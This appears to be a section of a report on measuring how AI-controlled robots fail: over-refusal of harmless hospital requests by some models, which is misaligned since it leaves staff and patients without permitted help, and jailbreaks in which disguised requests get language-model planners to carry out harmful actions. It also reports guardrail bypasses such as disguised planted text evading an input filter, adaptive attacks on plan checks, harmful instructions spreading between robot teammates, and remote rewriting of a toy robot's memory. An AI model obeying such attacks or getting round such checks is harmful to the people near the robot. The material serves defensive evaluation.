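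The two sets of results also show how much the definition of success matters. In its developers' test, SafeVLA completed 63.7% of the find-and-pick-up tasks. Tayal and Nambi count an attempt as successful only if it involves no violation, and SafeVLA succeeded in 34% of attempts in their test. They retrained the model, so the stricter definition may not explain the whole difference.

### Harmful requests, plain and disguised

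The best-known attack on robots' refusals is RoboPAIR, which Alexander Robey, George Pappas and colleagues published in 2024. It defeated the refusals of a self-driving model, a wheeled research vehicle and a robot dog almost every time. The dog ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which complied with 93.3% of harmful requests in a later hospital test even when nobody was attacking it. RoboPAIR showed that refusals on robots can fail almost completely, but it is poor evidence about the models that developers use now.

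*Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models, six from 2024 and two from 2025, as robot planners in a simulated household. All had a prompt-based safeguard: extra instructions to check each request and then the resulting plan. The table gives the results for GPT-4o and for Phi-4, a much smaller model from Microsoft. The last column is the product of the two before it.

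| Model and type of request | Got past the safeguards | Carried out, of those | Carried out, of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 27.4% | 26.4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, disguised | 93.2% | 77.6% | 72% |
| Phi-4, plain | 29.7% | 12.2% | 4% |
| Phi-4, disguised | 98.1% | 46.9% | 46% |

Disguised requests got past the safeguards more than 80% of the time on all eight models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor understanding of the physical effects of a series of actions. In the units of the worked example, where a safeguard's effort is the negative logarithm of its miss rate, GPT-4o and its safeguard contribute 1.29 against plain requests and 0.07 against disguised ones. They therefore offer real protection against people who simply ask, but almost none against determined attackers who disguise their requests.

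Phi-4 let more disguised requests through than GPT-4o but did less harm with them, because it was worse at turning them into working actions. A developer should not count this lack of skill as a safeguard, since the next version of the model will probably be more skilled. The first column of figures is therefore the better estimate of the miss rate.

Huang and colleagues then tried three more defences on GPT-4o. Disguised requests still got through 86.1% of the time with a filter on the model's inputs and outputs, 88.7% with a change in how the model chooses its words, and 76.5% with a formal check of the plan against safety rules.

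They also ran 20 disguised requests on a real robot arm with limits on its speed, acceleration and joint angles. Eighteen got past the safeguards, and the arm carried out 12. For safety, the researchers used a toy in place of the person and water in place of a toxic liquid, but described them to the model as the real things. They also gave the model the objects' coordinates so that perception errors would not affect the result. A robot that had to find the objects itself would probably have carried out fewer requests. With only 20 requests, the true share getting past the safeguards could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Five of the 20 were privacy violations, such as recording video without consent, which a speed limit cannot prevent.

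### How refusal varies between models

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026), the widest comparison of models, tested 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026 on 270 harmful instructions, given as plain requests. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot by choosing from 11 skills, and a program replied as if the robot had carried out each command. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. On average, 54.4% of responses did, with rates ranging from 6.3% for the best model to 98.1% for the worst.

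| Model family | Average violation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 13.5% |
| Gemini (Google) | 28.0% |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 36.9% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 63.4% |
| Gemma (Google) | 64.4% |
| Llama (Meta) | 80.7% |

Newer models did better. Among open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, larger ones also did better. The median violation rate was 72.8% for open-weight models and 23.7% for the rest. This gap matters for hospitals because rules on patient data often push them towards models they can run on their own computers, which are the open-weight ones.

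Buying a specialist model does not reliably lower the violation rate. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical models with the general models they were built from, and only seven had a lower rate. Adding medical knowledge can weaken the refusals a model learned earlier. A robot maker that trains a purchased model further on its own recordings runs a similar risk.

The models were better at refusing to commit theft or destroy equipment than at refusing to ignore an emergency or tamper with a medical device. One instruction was to increase the oxygen from a life-support machine. That order could be proper from a doctor but dangerous from a visitor, and the wording doesn't show who gave it. More refusal training would do little here. Telling the model who is giving the order might help more, provided the robot can establish this reliably.

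GPT models wrote most of the instructions and judged the responses, so the results could contain a shared bias. The two researchers checked 45 responses by hand and found the judgements reasonable. They switched off extended reasoning in nearly all the models that offered it, and a model that reasons before acting might do better. The 6.3% and 98.1% figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating the miss rate of a robot on a ward.

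### Ordinary requests and the models of late 2026

Most of the late-2026 models in a test that scores movements were not even fairly safe, even if newer models refuse better. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, control a robot arm. Their benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot. Without their proposed guardrail, the models had harm rates between 9.06% and 76.92%. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip.

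The two ends of that range are probably not comparable. The higher figure is exactly ten out of thirteen, which suggests that it comes from the physical tasks, while the lower one is consistent with three runs of each of the 92 simulated tasks. Zhu and colleagues also count potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, so a harm rate of 77% does not mean that three-quarters of the runs would have injured someone.

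The mix of tasks probably explains why these results look so much worse than the trend in refusals. The robot should turn down only 29 of the 92 simulated tasks, and even some of those sound harmless until the model looks at the scene. In the rest, the user's request is at least partly reasonable and the danger comes from something else. For example, a laptop stands between a cup and the coaster it should go on, or a cat jumps into a laundry basket while the arm is lifting a dumbbell to put in it. In other tasks, a planted note contains instructions, or the robot has to remember that a pan it moved earlier is hot. Refusal training helps little in these cases because the robot should usually take another path or stop halfway.

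Google DeepMind has begun to test some of these skills. Its model Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans a robot's work and hands the movements to a VLA model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the planner refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when unsure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that, in the company's tests, the model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. In those tests, it also followed safety instructions and detected people better than its predecessor and other leading models.

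A robot maker that knows a model outscores a rival still does not know how many people the robot will fail to notice. Google DeepMind itself does not treat the model as sufficient protection. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the stopping feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids use in safety-critical work such as healthcare and transport. For an earlier model that runs on the robot itself, the *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends adding both a reasoning model and low-level safety controllers.

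Some results that developers publish as measures of ability also matter for safety. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 can pick out the moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A robot pouring hot water into a mug could scald someone's hand if it stopped one second late.

### The cost of refusing too much

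A robot that refused every instruction would have a miss rate of zero but would be useless, so tests also need to measure over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. To do this, Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each of their 270 harmful instructions as a harmless one with similar wording. The 72 models refused 11.9% of these on average, but some recent models with low violation rates refused far more, including Claude Opus 4.6 (33.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (46.3%). If a hospital ward's robot refused 33.5% of such requests and received 50 a day, staff would have to do about 17 of the jobs themselves. Wrongful refusals can also harm patients, for instance by delaying medication.

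Across all 72 models, violation rates and over-refusal rates were unrelated, so a developer can lower one without raising the other. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, models with fewer violations refused more harmless requests. Better training seems able to reduce both kinds of error, but making a given family of models more cautious mostly replaces violations with over-refusals.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a stricter version of a model cuts the miss rate from 20% to 10% but raises over-refusal from 5% to 25%, and the robot receives 1,000 ordinary requests for each harmful one. The stricter version then refuses 2,000 more ordinary requests for each additional harmful request it stops. Over-refusal should be lower in everyday use than in the hospital test, where the harmless requests closely resembled harmful ones. Even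 so, a developer in this position may do better to spend the money on another safeguard, particularly since users who are constantly refused may look for a way to switch the protection off.

Adding a general reminder to behave responsibly to a model's prompt can make the model refuse harmless requests while preventing few violations. Nakao and Takemoto added such a reminder to the prompts of the 17 models with violation rates above 80%, and the average rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, refused 96.3% of harmless requests with the reminder, up from 7% without it. The experiment is a weak test of Pappas and colleagues' advice to put written rules of conduct in the model's standing instructions, because the reminder contained no rules about hospitals or robots.

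Training on actions can also make a model too cautious. When Tayal and Nambi replaced their graded safety ratings with a signal that showed only whether a collision occurred, a simulated arm's safety cost fell from 3.50 to 1.20, but its success rate dropped from 45% to 25%. Zhu and colleagues found that some models became overly cautious when people were near a physical robot, although they worked smoothly in similar simulated scenes. A developer who tests only in simulation could therefore miss this problem before selling the robot.

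### Measuring the miss rate of a particular robot

A developer can measure the model's miss rate by giving it harmful requests and recording the share it fails to stop. The other safeguards should be off during this test, or at least logged separately, so that the result measures the model alone and not the whole robot. The test therefore needs to run in simulation or use harmless stand-in objects. The developer can then use the requests that the model let through to test the guardrail.

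Testers should record what the model says, which commands it sends and what the robot does. A model that sends harmful commands has failed, even if it apologised first or the robot then failed to carry them out, for example because the gripper dropped a pair of scissors. The three outcomes in RoboRisk (harm, safe success, and safe but incomplete) are a good basis for scoring movements. The third shows when a model is staying safe by doing nothing.

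Harmful requests, planted text and ordinary requests that are dangerous in context have separate rows in the earlier table of routes. Each needs its own miss rate, because a single rate for the layer would hide the differences between them. Harmful requests need two rates, one for plain and one for disguised wording. With the GPT-4o figures, the overall miss rate for harmful requests is 31% if one in twenty is disguised and 60% if half are. The ordinary dangerous requests should come from the robot's actual job and involve the kettles, pets and cables it will encounter there. Tests should also vary the lighting. When Tayal and Nambi changed the lighting in a simulated room, SafeVLA's safety cost rose from 14.6 to 22.7.

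Small tests can badly underestimate how often a robot causes harm. If a robot completes 13 tasks without causing harm, its true harm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, it would have to complete about 300 varied tasks without causing harm. Running that many is practical in simulation but slow on a real arm. A sensible compromise is to run most of the tests in simulation and repeat a sample on the physical robot to check whether the results agree.

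Each new version of a model needs a new test, because industry averages do not predict the effect of a particular update. In the hospital study, newer models were better overall at refusing harmful requests, but progress within the Gemini and Qwen families was uneven. Google DeepMind published the results above in July 2026 and released a newer VLA model in November, so a customer who upgrades cannot assume that the July figures still apply. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026) includes the safety of upgrades as a separate test. If an update doubles a miss rate from 5% to 10%, a developer needs about 430 requests per version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Testing both versions on the same requests usually reduces that number.

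## Measuring what software checks and authentication prevent

The middleware can stop some harmful commands that the model lets through and some that never came from the model, but each kind needs its own safeguard. A plan check examines what the model proposes to do, while authentication confirms who sent a command, whatever its content.

### How RoboGuard checks a plan

RoboGuard is a guardrail for robots whose language model builds plans out of ready-made actions, such as going to a place. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe a process with four steps:

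1. The developer writes a few general safety rules in advance. The team used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. While the robot works, a second language model takes these rules and the robot's current map of places and objects, and works out what the rules mean in that scene. If a person is standing in region 2, the rule against harming anyone might become a ban on driving into region 2.
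2. The same model writes the specific rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what may happen over time. The ban becomes G ¬goto(region 2), which means that the robot may never go to region 2. Joining all n rules gives a single specification, φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, where ∧ means "and".
3. An ordinary program turns φ into an automaton, a diagram of safe and unsafe states connected by arrows. It then follows the arrows for each action in the proposed plan. If the last state is safe, the plan goes ahead.
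4. If the last state is unsafe, the program discards the plan and substitutes one that satisfies φ.

The checking model never sees the user's request, so wording that misleads the planning model cannot mislead it in the same way. This removes one cause of failure that the two models could share. Both were GPT-4o in the tests, so pairing them would be risky if both read the request.

Ravichandran and colleagues tried seven kinds of harmful request, each in ten wordings, in three types of simulated environment, for a total of 210 runs per attack. In the adaptive tests, the attacker developed the requests against the guarded robot, with increasing access to the guardrail's internal workings.

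| Test | Unsafe plans executed without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Requests in a standard disguise | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Adaptive, no inside knowledge | – | 2.5% |
| Adaptive, attacker sees the map | – | 2.9% |
| Adaptive, attacker sees the derived rules | – | 3.8% |
| Adaptive, attacker sees both | – | 5.2% |

The RoboPAIR row is the most useful for a budget. Because 92.3% of those requests had already got past the planning model, the row is close to a test of the guardrail on requests the model missed. The guardrail's miss rate is about 2.3 / 92.3, or 2.5%.

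RoboGuard also allowed all ten safe tasks. On a physical wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. With only 35 attempts, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 8%.

Each check takes one query to the language model and about 4,330 tokens, the word fragments that AI companies charge for. A robot that checked a plan every minute for eight hours would use about 2.1 million tokens a day. An attacker needs 15 queries and several times as many tokens, which Ravichandran and colleagues see as an extra burden on attackers. But the robot's operator pays to check every plan, even when no one is attacking.

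A language model is also too slow to check every movement in a fast control loop. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to August 2026, suggests combining quick geometric checks on each movement with slower checks by an AI model. The slower checks would run more often when something looked uncertain or abnormal.

### What RoboGuard's guarantee covers

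Ravichandran and colleagues prove that any plan RoboGuard lets through satisfies the specification φ, whatever plan the model proposed. They do not prove that φ is right. If the second model fails to derive a rule, the program will correctly enforce an incomplete specification. Some test failures happened this way. For example, the second model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

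The protection therefore depends heavily on how the second model writes the rules. In a test in simulated offices, 4.3% of attacks succeeded when the model reasoned step by step before writing them. Without that reasoning, 12.8% succeeded, so a developer who switched it off to save tokens would roughly triple the share of attacks that succeed. The figure rose to 25.7% when the researchers also made the model's choice of words more random.

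RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In the physical trial, someone told the robot to find a person and run into them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had no rule to apply and let the robot explore. When the robot detected a person, RoboGuard derived a rule and blocked the collision. If the camera had missed the person, RoboGuard would not have derived the rule. Ravichandran and colleagues accept that a badly corrupted map would cause safety failures, and that temporal logic may not suit tasks where the physics of the movement matters.

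### A later design and a harder test

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) retests RoboGuard and proposes an alternative, RuleGraph. The paper examines mixed instructions, in which one harmful step sits among several reasonable ones. RoboGuard's published algorithm either keeps a plan or replaces it entirely, so it cannot remove just the harmful step.

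RuleGraph splits the instruction into parts, assesses each one in the context of the whole, and derives a safe goal from the acceptable parts. For every relevant safety rule, a language model writes a plan that reaches this goal, and another call to the model checks whether the plan obeys the rule. RuleGraph merges these plans in pairs, checking each result, until one plan satisfies all the rules. The checking call does not receive the planner's justification, so a persuasive justification cannot get an unsafe plan approved.

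The comparison used 70 purely harmful instructions and 97 that were mostly mixed. SafePlan, an earlier guardrail, screens the instruction before verifying the plan.

| Guardrail | Harmful instructions that succeeded | The same, with an adaptive attacker | Mixed set: attacks that succeeded | Mixed set: handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | 5.71% | 10.00% | 9.28% | 16.49% |
| SafePlan | 2.86% | 8.57% | 5.15% | 19.59% |
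| RuleGraph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83.51% |

RoboGuard's 5.71% is four misses in 70, which is statistically compatible with the 2.3% in the original study. Taheri and colleagues traced every miss to an error in the derived rules. In one case, the second model should have written a rule against leaving an oven on with its door open, but its rule prohibited switching the oven off. In another, a derived rule required the robot to put a carbon monoxide detector on a closet shelf, which was the attacker's goal. A rule matching that goal is surprising if the second model was never given the request, so the version they tested may have differed from the original.

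The last column matters at least as much for a working robot. RoboGuard stopped over 90% of the attacks in the mixed set but handled only about one instruction in six correctly. This problem did not show up on ten safe tasks, where its record was perfect. RuleGraph did much better and also completed all 40 instructions in a separate safe set.

However, RuleGraph needs far more computing than RoboGuard. In an example with three relevant rules, RuleGraph goes through five planning steps, each with at least one model call to write the plan and one to judge it. That makes at least ten calls, besides those that split the instruction and derive the goal, while RoboGuard makes one. Taheri and colleagues also designed both RuleGraph and the mixed test set. Zero successes in 97 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of 3%.

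A simpler version that gave all the rules to one planning step let through 2.06% of attacks in the mixed set and handled 67.01% of the instructions correctly. A developer with limited computing power might reasonably prefer that version.

Neither study shows that formal checks generally stop nearly all disguised requests. In Huang, Yang and colleagues' household test, most disguised requests got past a different formal check. A checker that uses a language model to derive its rules may also make the same errors about physical effects as the planner. Developers should therefore test plan checks on harmless-looking steps that together cause harm, as well as on misleading wording.

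### Filtering the text a robot reads

Some guardrails check the model's inputs instead of its plans. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, June 2026) tested one such filter, entirely in simulation, against text and speech planted in a robot's surroundings. A wheeled robot running ROS 2 was supposed to go to one zone, and a planted-text attack succeeded if the robot went to another. Without the filter, these text attacks succeeded an average of 83.5% of the time across five language models.

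The filter first compares the text with a list of suspicious words and patterns. It blocks some matches immediately and sends others to a language model for a second check. It stopped all the known forms of attack and allowed all 20 harmless commands. When Dorzhiev disguised the planted text, 58 of 570 attempts (10.2%) got through.

All 58 successes behind that average came from two of the 19 disguises, which worked in 30 of 30 and 28 of 30 attempts. An attacker who finds either one will therefore succeed almost every time. Text in both disguises passed the word-list check, so the language model never examined it.

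Dorzhiev first measured a bypass rate of 52.6% using a simplified version of the filter. The version that ran on the simulated robot had a bypass rate of 10.2%. A developer can get a badly wrong miss rate by testing a version slightly different from the one the customer receives.

The filter inspected text but not sensor messages. When Dorzhiev sent the robot's software falsified distance readings, the robot turned or stopped without cause in all 90 attempts. The test used only one language model and no live sensor. Dorzhiev considers the result unsurprising because nothing compared the readings with other evidence.

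A plan check that relied on the same readings could have approved the robot's actions. Authenticated messaging would have blocked this attack by rejecting readings from an unauthorised program. It would not have rejected false readings that someone had caused a genuine sensor to produce.

### Authentication and permissions in ROS 2

In ROS 2, a robot's software consists of many programs that exchange messages on named channels called topics. One program might publish camera images, and another might publish speed commands for the motor software. By default, any program that joins the same DDS network can publish on any topic without a password, so an intruder on the network can send speed commands.

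*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that DDS has optional security extensions for authentication, encryption and access control. With authentication on, each program must use a private key and a certificate to prove its identity before it can join. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the messages, and an added code reveals any alteration. For access control, a signed list of permissions specifies which topics each program may publish or read.

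Permissions limit the damage when an intruder takes over a genuine program. A hijacked camera driver, for example, still has a valid key, so it passes authentication, but permissions can prevent it from publishing speed commands. They cannot prevent it from publishing false images, because the driver needs permission to publish images.

These protections slow messages down. *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) reported that they almost doubled the delay in some cases and could greatly reduce the amount of data the network carried. A virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts all traffic between two computers, usually performed better, but it does not control which program may publish on which topic, so it replaces only part of the protection.

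More recently, *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) found that security added a fixed overhead to each message, which affected small messages most. Speed commands are small and frequent, so the overhead of protecting them is relatively high. Protecting messages in batches reduced the overhead, but a robot can't hold back a stop command while it fills a batch. The developer should measure the delay on the robot's own control loop before deciding that security is too slow.

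Labour is probably the larger expense. Engineers have to issue a key to every program, write its permissions, and update both whenever the software changes. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that stored keys and configuration can remain weak points even when ROS 2's security features are on. For instance, a developer in a hurry may let every program publish everything, which leaves the robot with authentication but no useful access control.

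Many developers don't turn the security features on. Dorzhiev describes ROS 2 without DDS security as the common configuration, but gives no count. Attackers can exploit a large share of known robot flaws without logging in, which indirectly supports this claim.

Research on AI-controlled robots has also paid little attention to securing middleware such as ROS. Of the 61 defences that Liu and colleagues catalogued, 46 covered the commands and actions that a model issues, and only two covered middleware and networks. ROS and DDS were among the most studied subjects in Surve and colleagues' review, but that review searched a different literature.

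### Signed updates and device credentials

A robot must also verify that new software comes from its maker. A signed update carries a code that only the maker's private key can produce, and the robot rejects any update whose code fails the check. The cryptography costs very little per robot. Most of the expense is in guarding the private key, because anyone who stole it could install software on the whole fleet.

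Robots that connect to the maker's servers also need device credentials. Each robot should have its own, and the servers should check which robots a credential may command. Without that second check, someone can gain access to other people's robots, as happened with DJI's Romo robot vacuums. Fortune (2026) reported that DJI's servers had treated the researcher Sammy Azdoufal as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. Azdoufal could see through their cameras, switch on their microphones and produce floor plans of strangers' homes.

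DJI says the connections were encrypted throughout. Encryption kept outsiders from reading the traffic, but it could not stop the server from giving the wrong person access. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* reports that a DJI spokesperson said the flaw was fixed about half an hour before Azdoufal demonstrated that thousands of vacuums were still reachable. DJI later described two patches, from 8 and 10 February. Customers who ask for evidence of a fix should therefore ask who has tested it.

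The Shark vacuums had a similar weakness in their permissions. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the researcher who found it saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in a single cloud region in one day. About 674,000 of those vacuums sent a reply associated with the vulnerable command feature. The researcher did not take them over, but the count suggests how many robots one faulty permission might affect. Shark fixed the weakness on its servers, so owners had nothing to install. A server fix can protect a whole fleet at once, whereas a fix to the robot's own software protects only the robots that receive it.

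### The Unitree and Eiliko disclosures

Official records of flaws in two Unitree robots describe missing authentication in several places. NVD's *CVE-2026-27509*, a February 2026 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, concerns the Go2 robot dog. One of the robot's DDS topics had no authentication or permissions, so someone on the local network could use it to add code that ran with full control of the robot's computer and survived a restart. Signing the official updates would not have prevented the attack, because the code did not arrive as an update. The record rates the severity at 8.5 out of 10.

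The flaws in Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid became public in August. *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity agency INCIBE, lists an unauthenticated connection to the robot's DDS messages and an encryption key that any program on the robot could read, and rates the severity at 8.7. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) covers the Bluetooth route and classifies the weakness as "Missing Authentication for Critical Function".

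Unitree's cloud service had a further gap. It checked that a person had a valid account but not that the account owned the robot, so anyone with an account could obtain another robot's key. The Hacker News reports that Unitree added an ownership check in July, before the flaws became public.

Eiliko, a small talking robot made by Energize Lab, shows how a weakness in the middleware can defeat safeguards in the model. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes an October 2026 investigation by The Verge. Azdoufal, who had also found the DJI flaw, could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active robots. The data included more than 31,000 children's profiles. Qué!'s *El robot Eiliko guarda tus secretos en servidores chinos* (2026) blames access controls so weak that anyone could get in easily, and a lack of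 real encryption.

Azdoufal could also rewrite a robot's memory and change how its language model replied. Boero (2026), in *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé*, describes this as taking over the toy's personality remotely. In a test, a reporter's own Eiliko said that the reporter's parents had died in a car accident. Some of the model's safeguards still worked, and it advised against getting into a stranger's car. But after another remote change, it gave sexually explicit and coercive commands. Azdoufal said that an attacker could make such changes to the whole fleet at once. More safety training might have made the model harder to corrupt, but it would not have protected the conversations.

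| Robot | Missing control | What an intruder could reach | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 | Authentication and permissions on a DDS topic | Full control of the robot's computer from the local network | No fixed version named in the official record |
| Unitree G1 EDU | Authentication on the robot, ownership check in the cloud | Full control of the movement computer from the local network or Bluetooth range | Cloud check added in July; September update reportedly blocks the attack |
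| DJI Romo | Check on which vacuums a credential may command | Cameras, microphones and floor plans of nearly 7,000 vacuums | Patched in February |
| Shark vacuums | Narrow permissions for each device | Remote control and, on some models, the camera and stored map | Fixed on the servers in July |
| Eiliko | Effective encryption and access control | Conversations, and the robot's memory and replies | Unclear; the company would not answer questions |

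Several of these gaps were basic. Checking whether an account owns a robot is routine for an online service and costs far less than assembling a large safety-training dataset.

### Estimating authentication's miss rate

The miss rate of authentication depends on who attacks, so it has no natural equivalent of RoboGuard's 2.5% miss rate. When authentication works properly, it stops nearly everyone who lacks a valid credential but doesn't stop anyone who has one. Its miss rate is therefore roughly the share of false commands that come from someone with a valid credential or enter through a channel the developer forgot to protect.

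A developer can look for unprotected channels by listing every way into the robot, including Bluetooth set-up, the phone app, the cloud service and any maintenance port, and trying each one without credentials. The developer can then try one robot's credentials on another robot, and one program's credentials on topics it should not have access to. Trying one robot's credentials on another would have exposed the DJI and Shark flaws. Each failure found this way has a specific cause that an engineer can fix, whereas a model's failures tend to be scattered across many kinds of request.

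Suppose the robot with invented miss rates receives 100 harmful requests and two false messages a year. Its plan check misses 30% of the harmful requests, its authentication misses 90% of the false messages, and it makes 3.9 harmful movements a year. Reducing the plan check's miss rate to 10%, which is RoboGuard's result against Taheri and colleagues' adaptive attacker, lowers that number to 1.9. Reducing authentication's miss rate to 20% instead lowers it only to 3.2.

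However, the better authentication prevents 0.35 harmful movements per false message, while the better plan check prevents only 0.02 per harmful request. If the two cost the same and attackers don't switch from one method to the other, authentication is the better purchase whenever the robot receives more than one false message for every 17.5 harmful requests.

### Spread between robots in a team

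Robots that work together can pass on a harmful instruction even when every message comes from a genuine teammate. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams patrolling a warehouse, working in a hospital and escorting dangerous cargo. Each robot had its own language model and coordinated with the others through messages in ordinary language. The attacker could talk to only one robot.

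The researchers recorded 832 unsafe events. The robot in contact with the attacker triggered 320 of them directly, and messages forwarded by other robots triggered the other 512 (61.5%), so a developer who tested only the first robot would have missed most of the events. In 44.2% of the events, the harmful influence had passed through at least three steps.

Rule-breaking spread to other robots even when the first robot was good at refusing harmful requests. In the warehouse, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 100 out of 100 on a separate test of resistance to harmful requests, but 0.62 for infectiousness, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far the other robots then broke their rules. The only defence in these simulations was a set of written instructions to each model about its role, permitted actions and safety constraints. The results are therefore poor evidence about robot teams with stronger guardrails,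 and newer models may behave differently.

Message authentication would prevent little here, because the forwarded messages do come from the robots named as their senders. A plan check on each robot is more promising. If its rules come from the scene rather than the conversation, it can reject an unsafe plan whether a user or a teammate suggested it. Huang, Liu and colleagues did not test such a check.

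An attack can also spread between robots through a software flaw. Olivier Laflamme showed that one compromised Unitree G1 could take over another, but tested this with only two robots in one room. Unitree's cloud ownership check prevents that particular demonstration from working. Authentication and permissions help against this kind of spread because the second robot can reject commands that the first has no authority to send.

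Liu and colleagues recommend that robots in teams that share information treat each other's messages as claims that need independent evidence. For example, a warehouse robot told that an aisle is empty could wait for its own sensors to confirm it before speeding up.

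## Measuring what physical limits and independent stops prevent

A robot's motors produce every harmful movement, so a limit on them can restrict movements that result from a harmful request, a false network message or a model's mistake without identifying the cause. But the limit relies on a few measurements, such as speed, force and position, and it protects people only when those measurements reflect the danger.

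### Limits and stops

The simplest safeguards limit the robot's speed, force and reach. A speed limit shortens the stopping distance and gives people time to move away. A force limit caps the current to the motors or halts the arm when it meets unexpected resistance. A reach limit uses a mechanical block or a check on the joint angles to keep the arm out of a zone.

A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button, while a protective stop triggers automatically, for example when a laser scanner detects someone nearby. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the international committee on robot standards, lists both as mandatory for industrial robot installations. These installations must also have a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second.

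A protective stop works only if the sensor detects the person early enough. Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second, its safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then slows by 2 metres per second each second. It stops after 0.6 seconds, having travelled 0.35 metres. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, a common assumption in safety engineering, covers another 0.96 metres in that time. The sensor must therefore detect the person at least 1.31 metres away, plus a margin for measurement error. If the system relied on an AI model to recognise the person and took 0.5 seconds to react instead of 0.1, the distance would grow to 2.35 metres. Li and colleagues warn that delay can make a correct safety decision ineffective.

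### How a barrier function changes a command

Stopping whenever the arm comes near something would interrupt a lot of work. A control barrier function instead changes a command only as much as safety requires. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start with a function h(x) of the robot's state x, such as its position and speed. The function is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A filter then allows only commands u that satisfy:

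ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often a constant multiplied by h. The inequality allows h to fall quickly well inside the safe set, only slowly as h approaches zero, and not at all at zero, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter selects the one that minimises ‖u − u_model‖², the squared distance from the model's command.

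For example, suppose a gripper slides along a rail towards someone's hand at a speed v of 1 metre per second. Its hardest braking, a, is 2 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/(2a) = 0.25 metres to stop. If d is the distance to the hand, a suitable function is h = d − v²/(2a), which is the distance that would remain after the hardest possible stop. With the command u as an acceleration, ḣ = −v − vu/a, and the inequality becomes:

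u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

The table uses α = 4 per second and a model that keeps commanding the gripper to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. Each row assumes the gripper is moving at 1 metre per second.

| Distance to the hand | h | Highest acceleration allowed | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 0.75 m | 4 m/s² | Passes the command unchanged |
| 0.50 m | 0.25 m | 0 | Holds the speed steady |
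| 0.35 m | 0.10 m | −1.2 m/s² | Brakes moderately |
| 0.25 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | Brakes as hard as possible |
| 0.20 m | −0.05 m | −2.4 m/s² | Brakes as hard as possible, but too late |

In the last row, the gripper has not touched the hand but can no longer avoid touching it. ShieldVLA's safety critic must learn to recognise such states from examples, whereas here they can be calculated from a formula and the strength of the brakes.

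The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the numbers in the formula. If a heavy load reduced braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, the gripper would need another 8 centimetres to stop. A camera that overestimated the distance by 10 centimetres would cause a similar error.

### Barrier filters on VLA models

*VLSA* describes AEGIS, a filter that adds a barrier function to an existing VLA model without retraining it. At the start of a task, an AI model identifies the object most likely to be in the way. Other software locates that object with depth cameras, then encloses it and the gripper in ellipsoids. Here h is the gap between the two ellipsoids, and α is 10 per second. A gripper 2 centimetres from the object may therefore approach it at no more than 20 centimetres per second.

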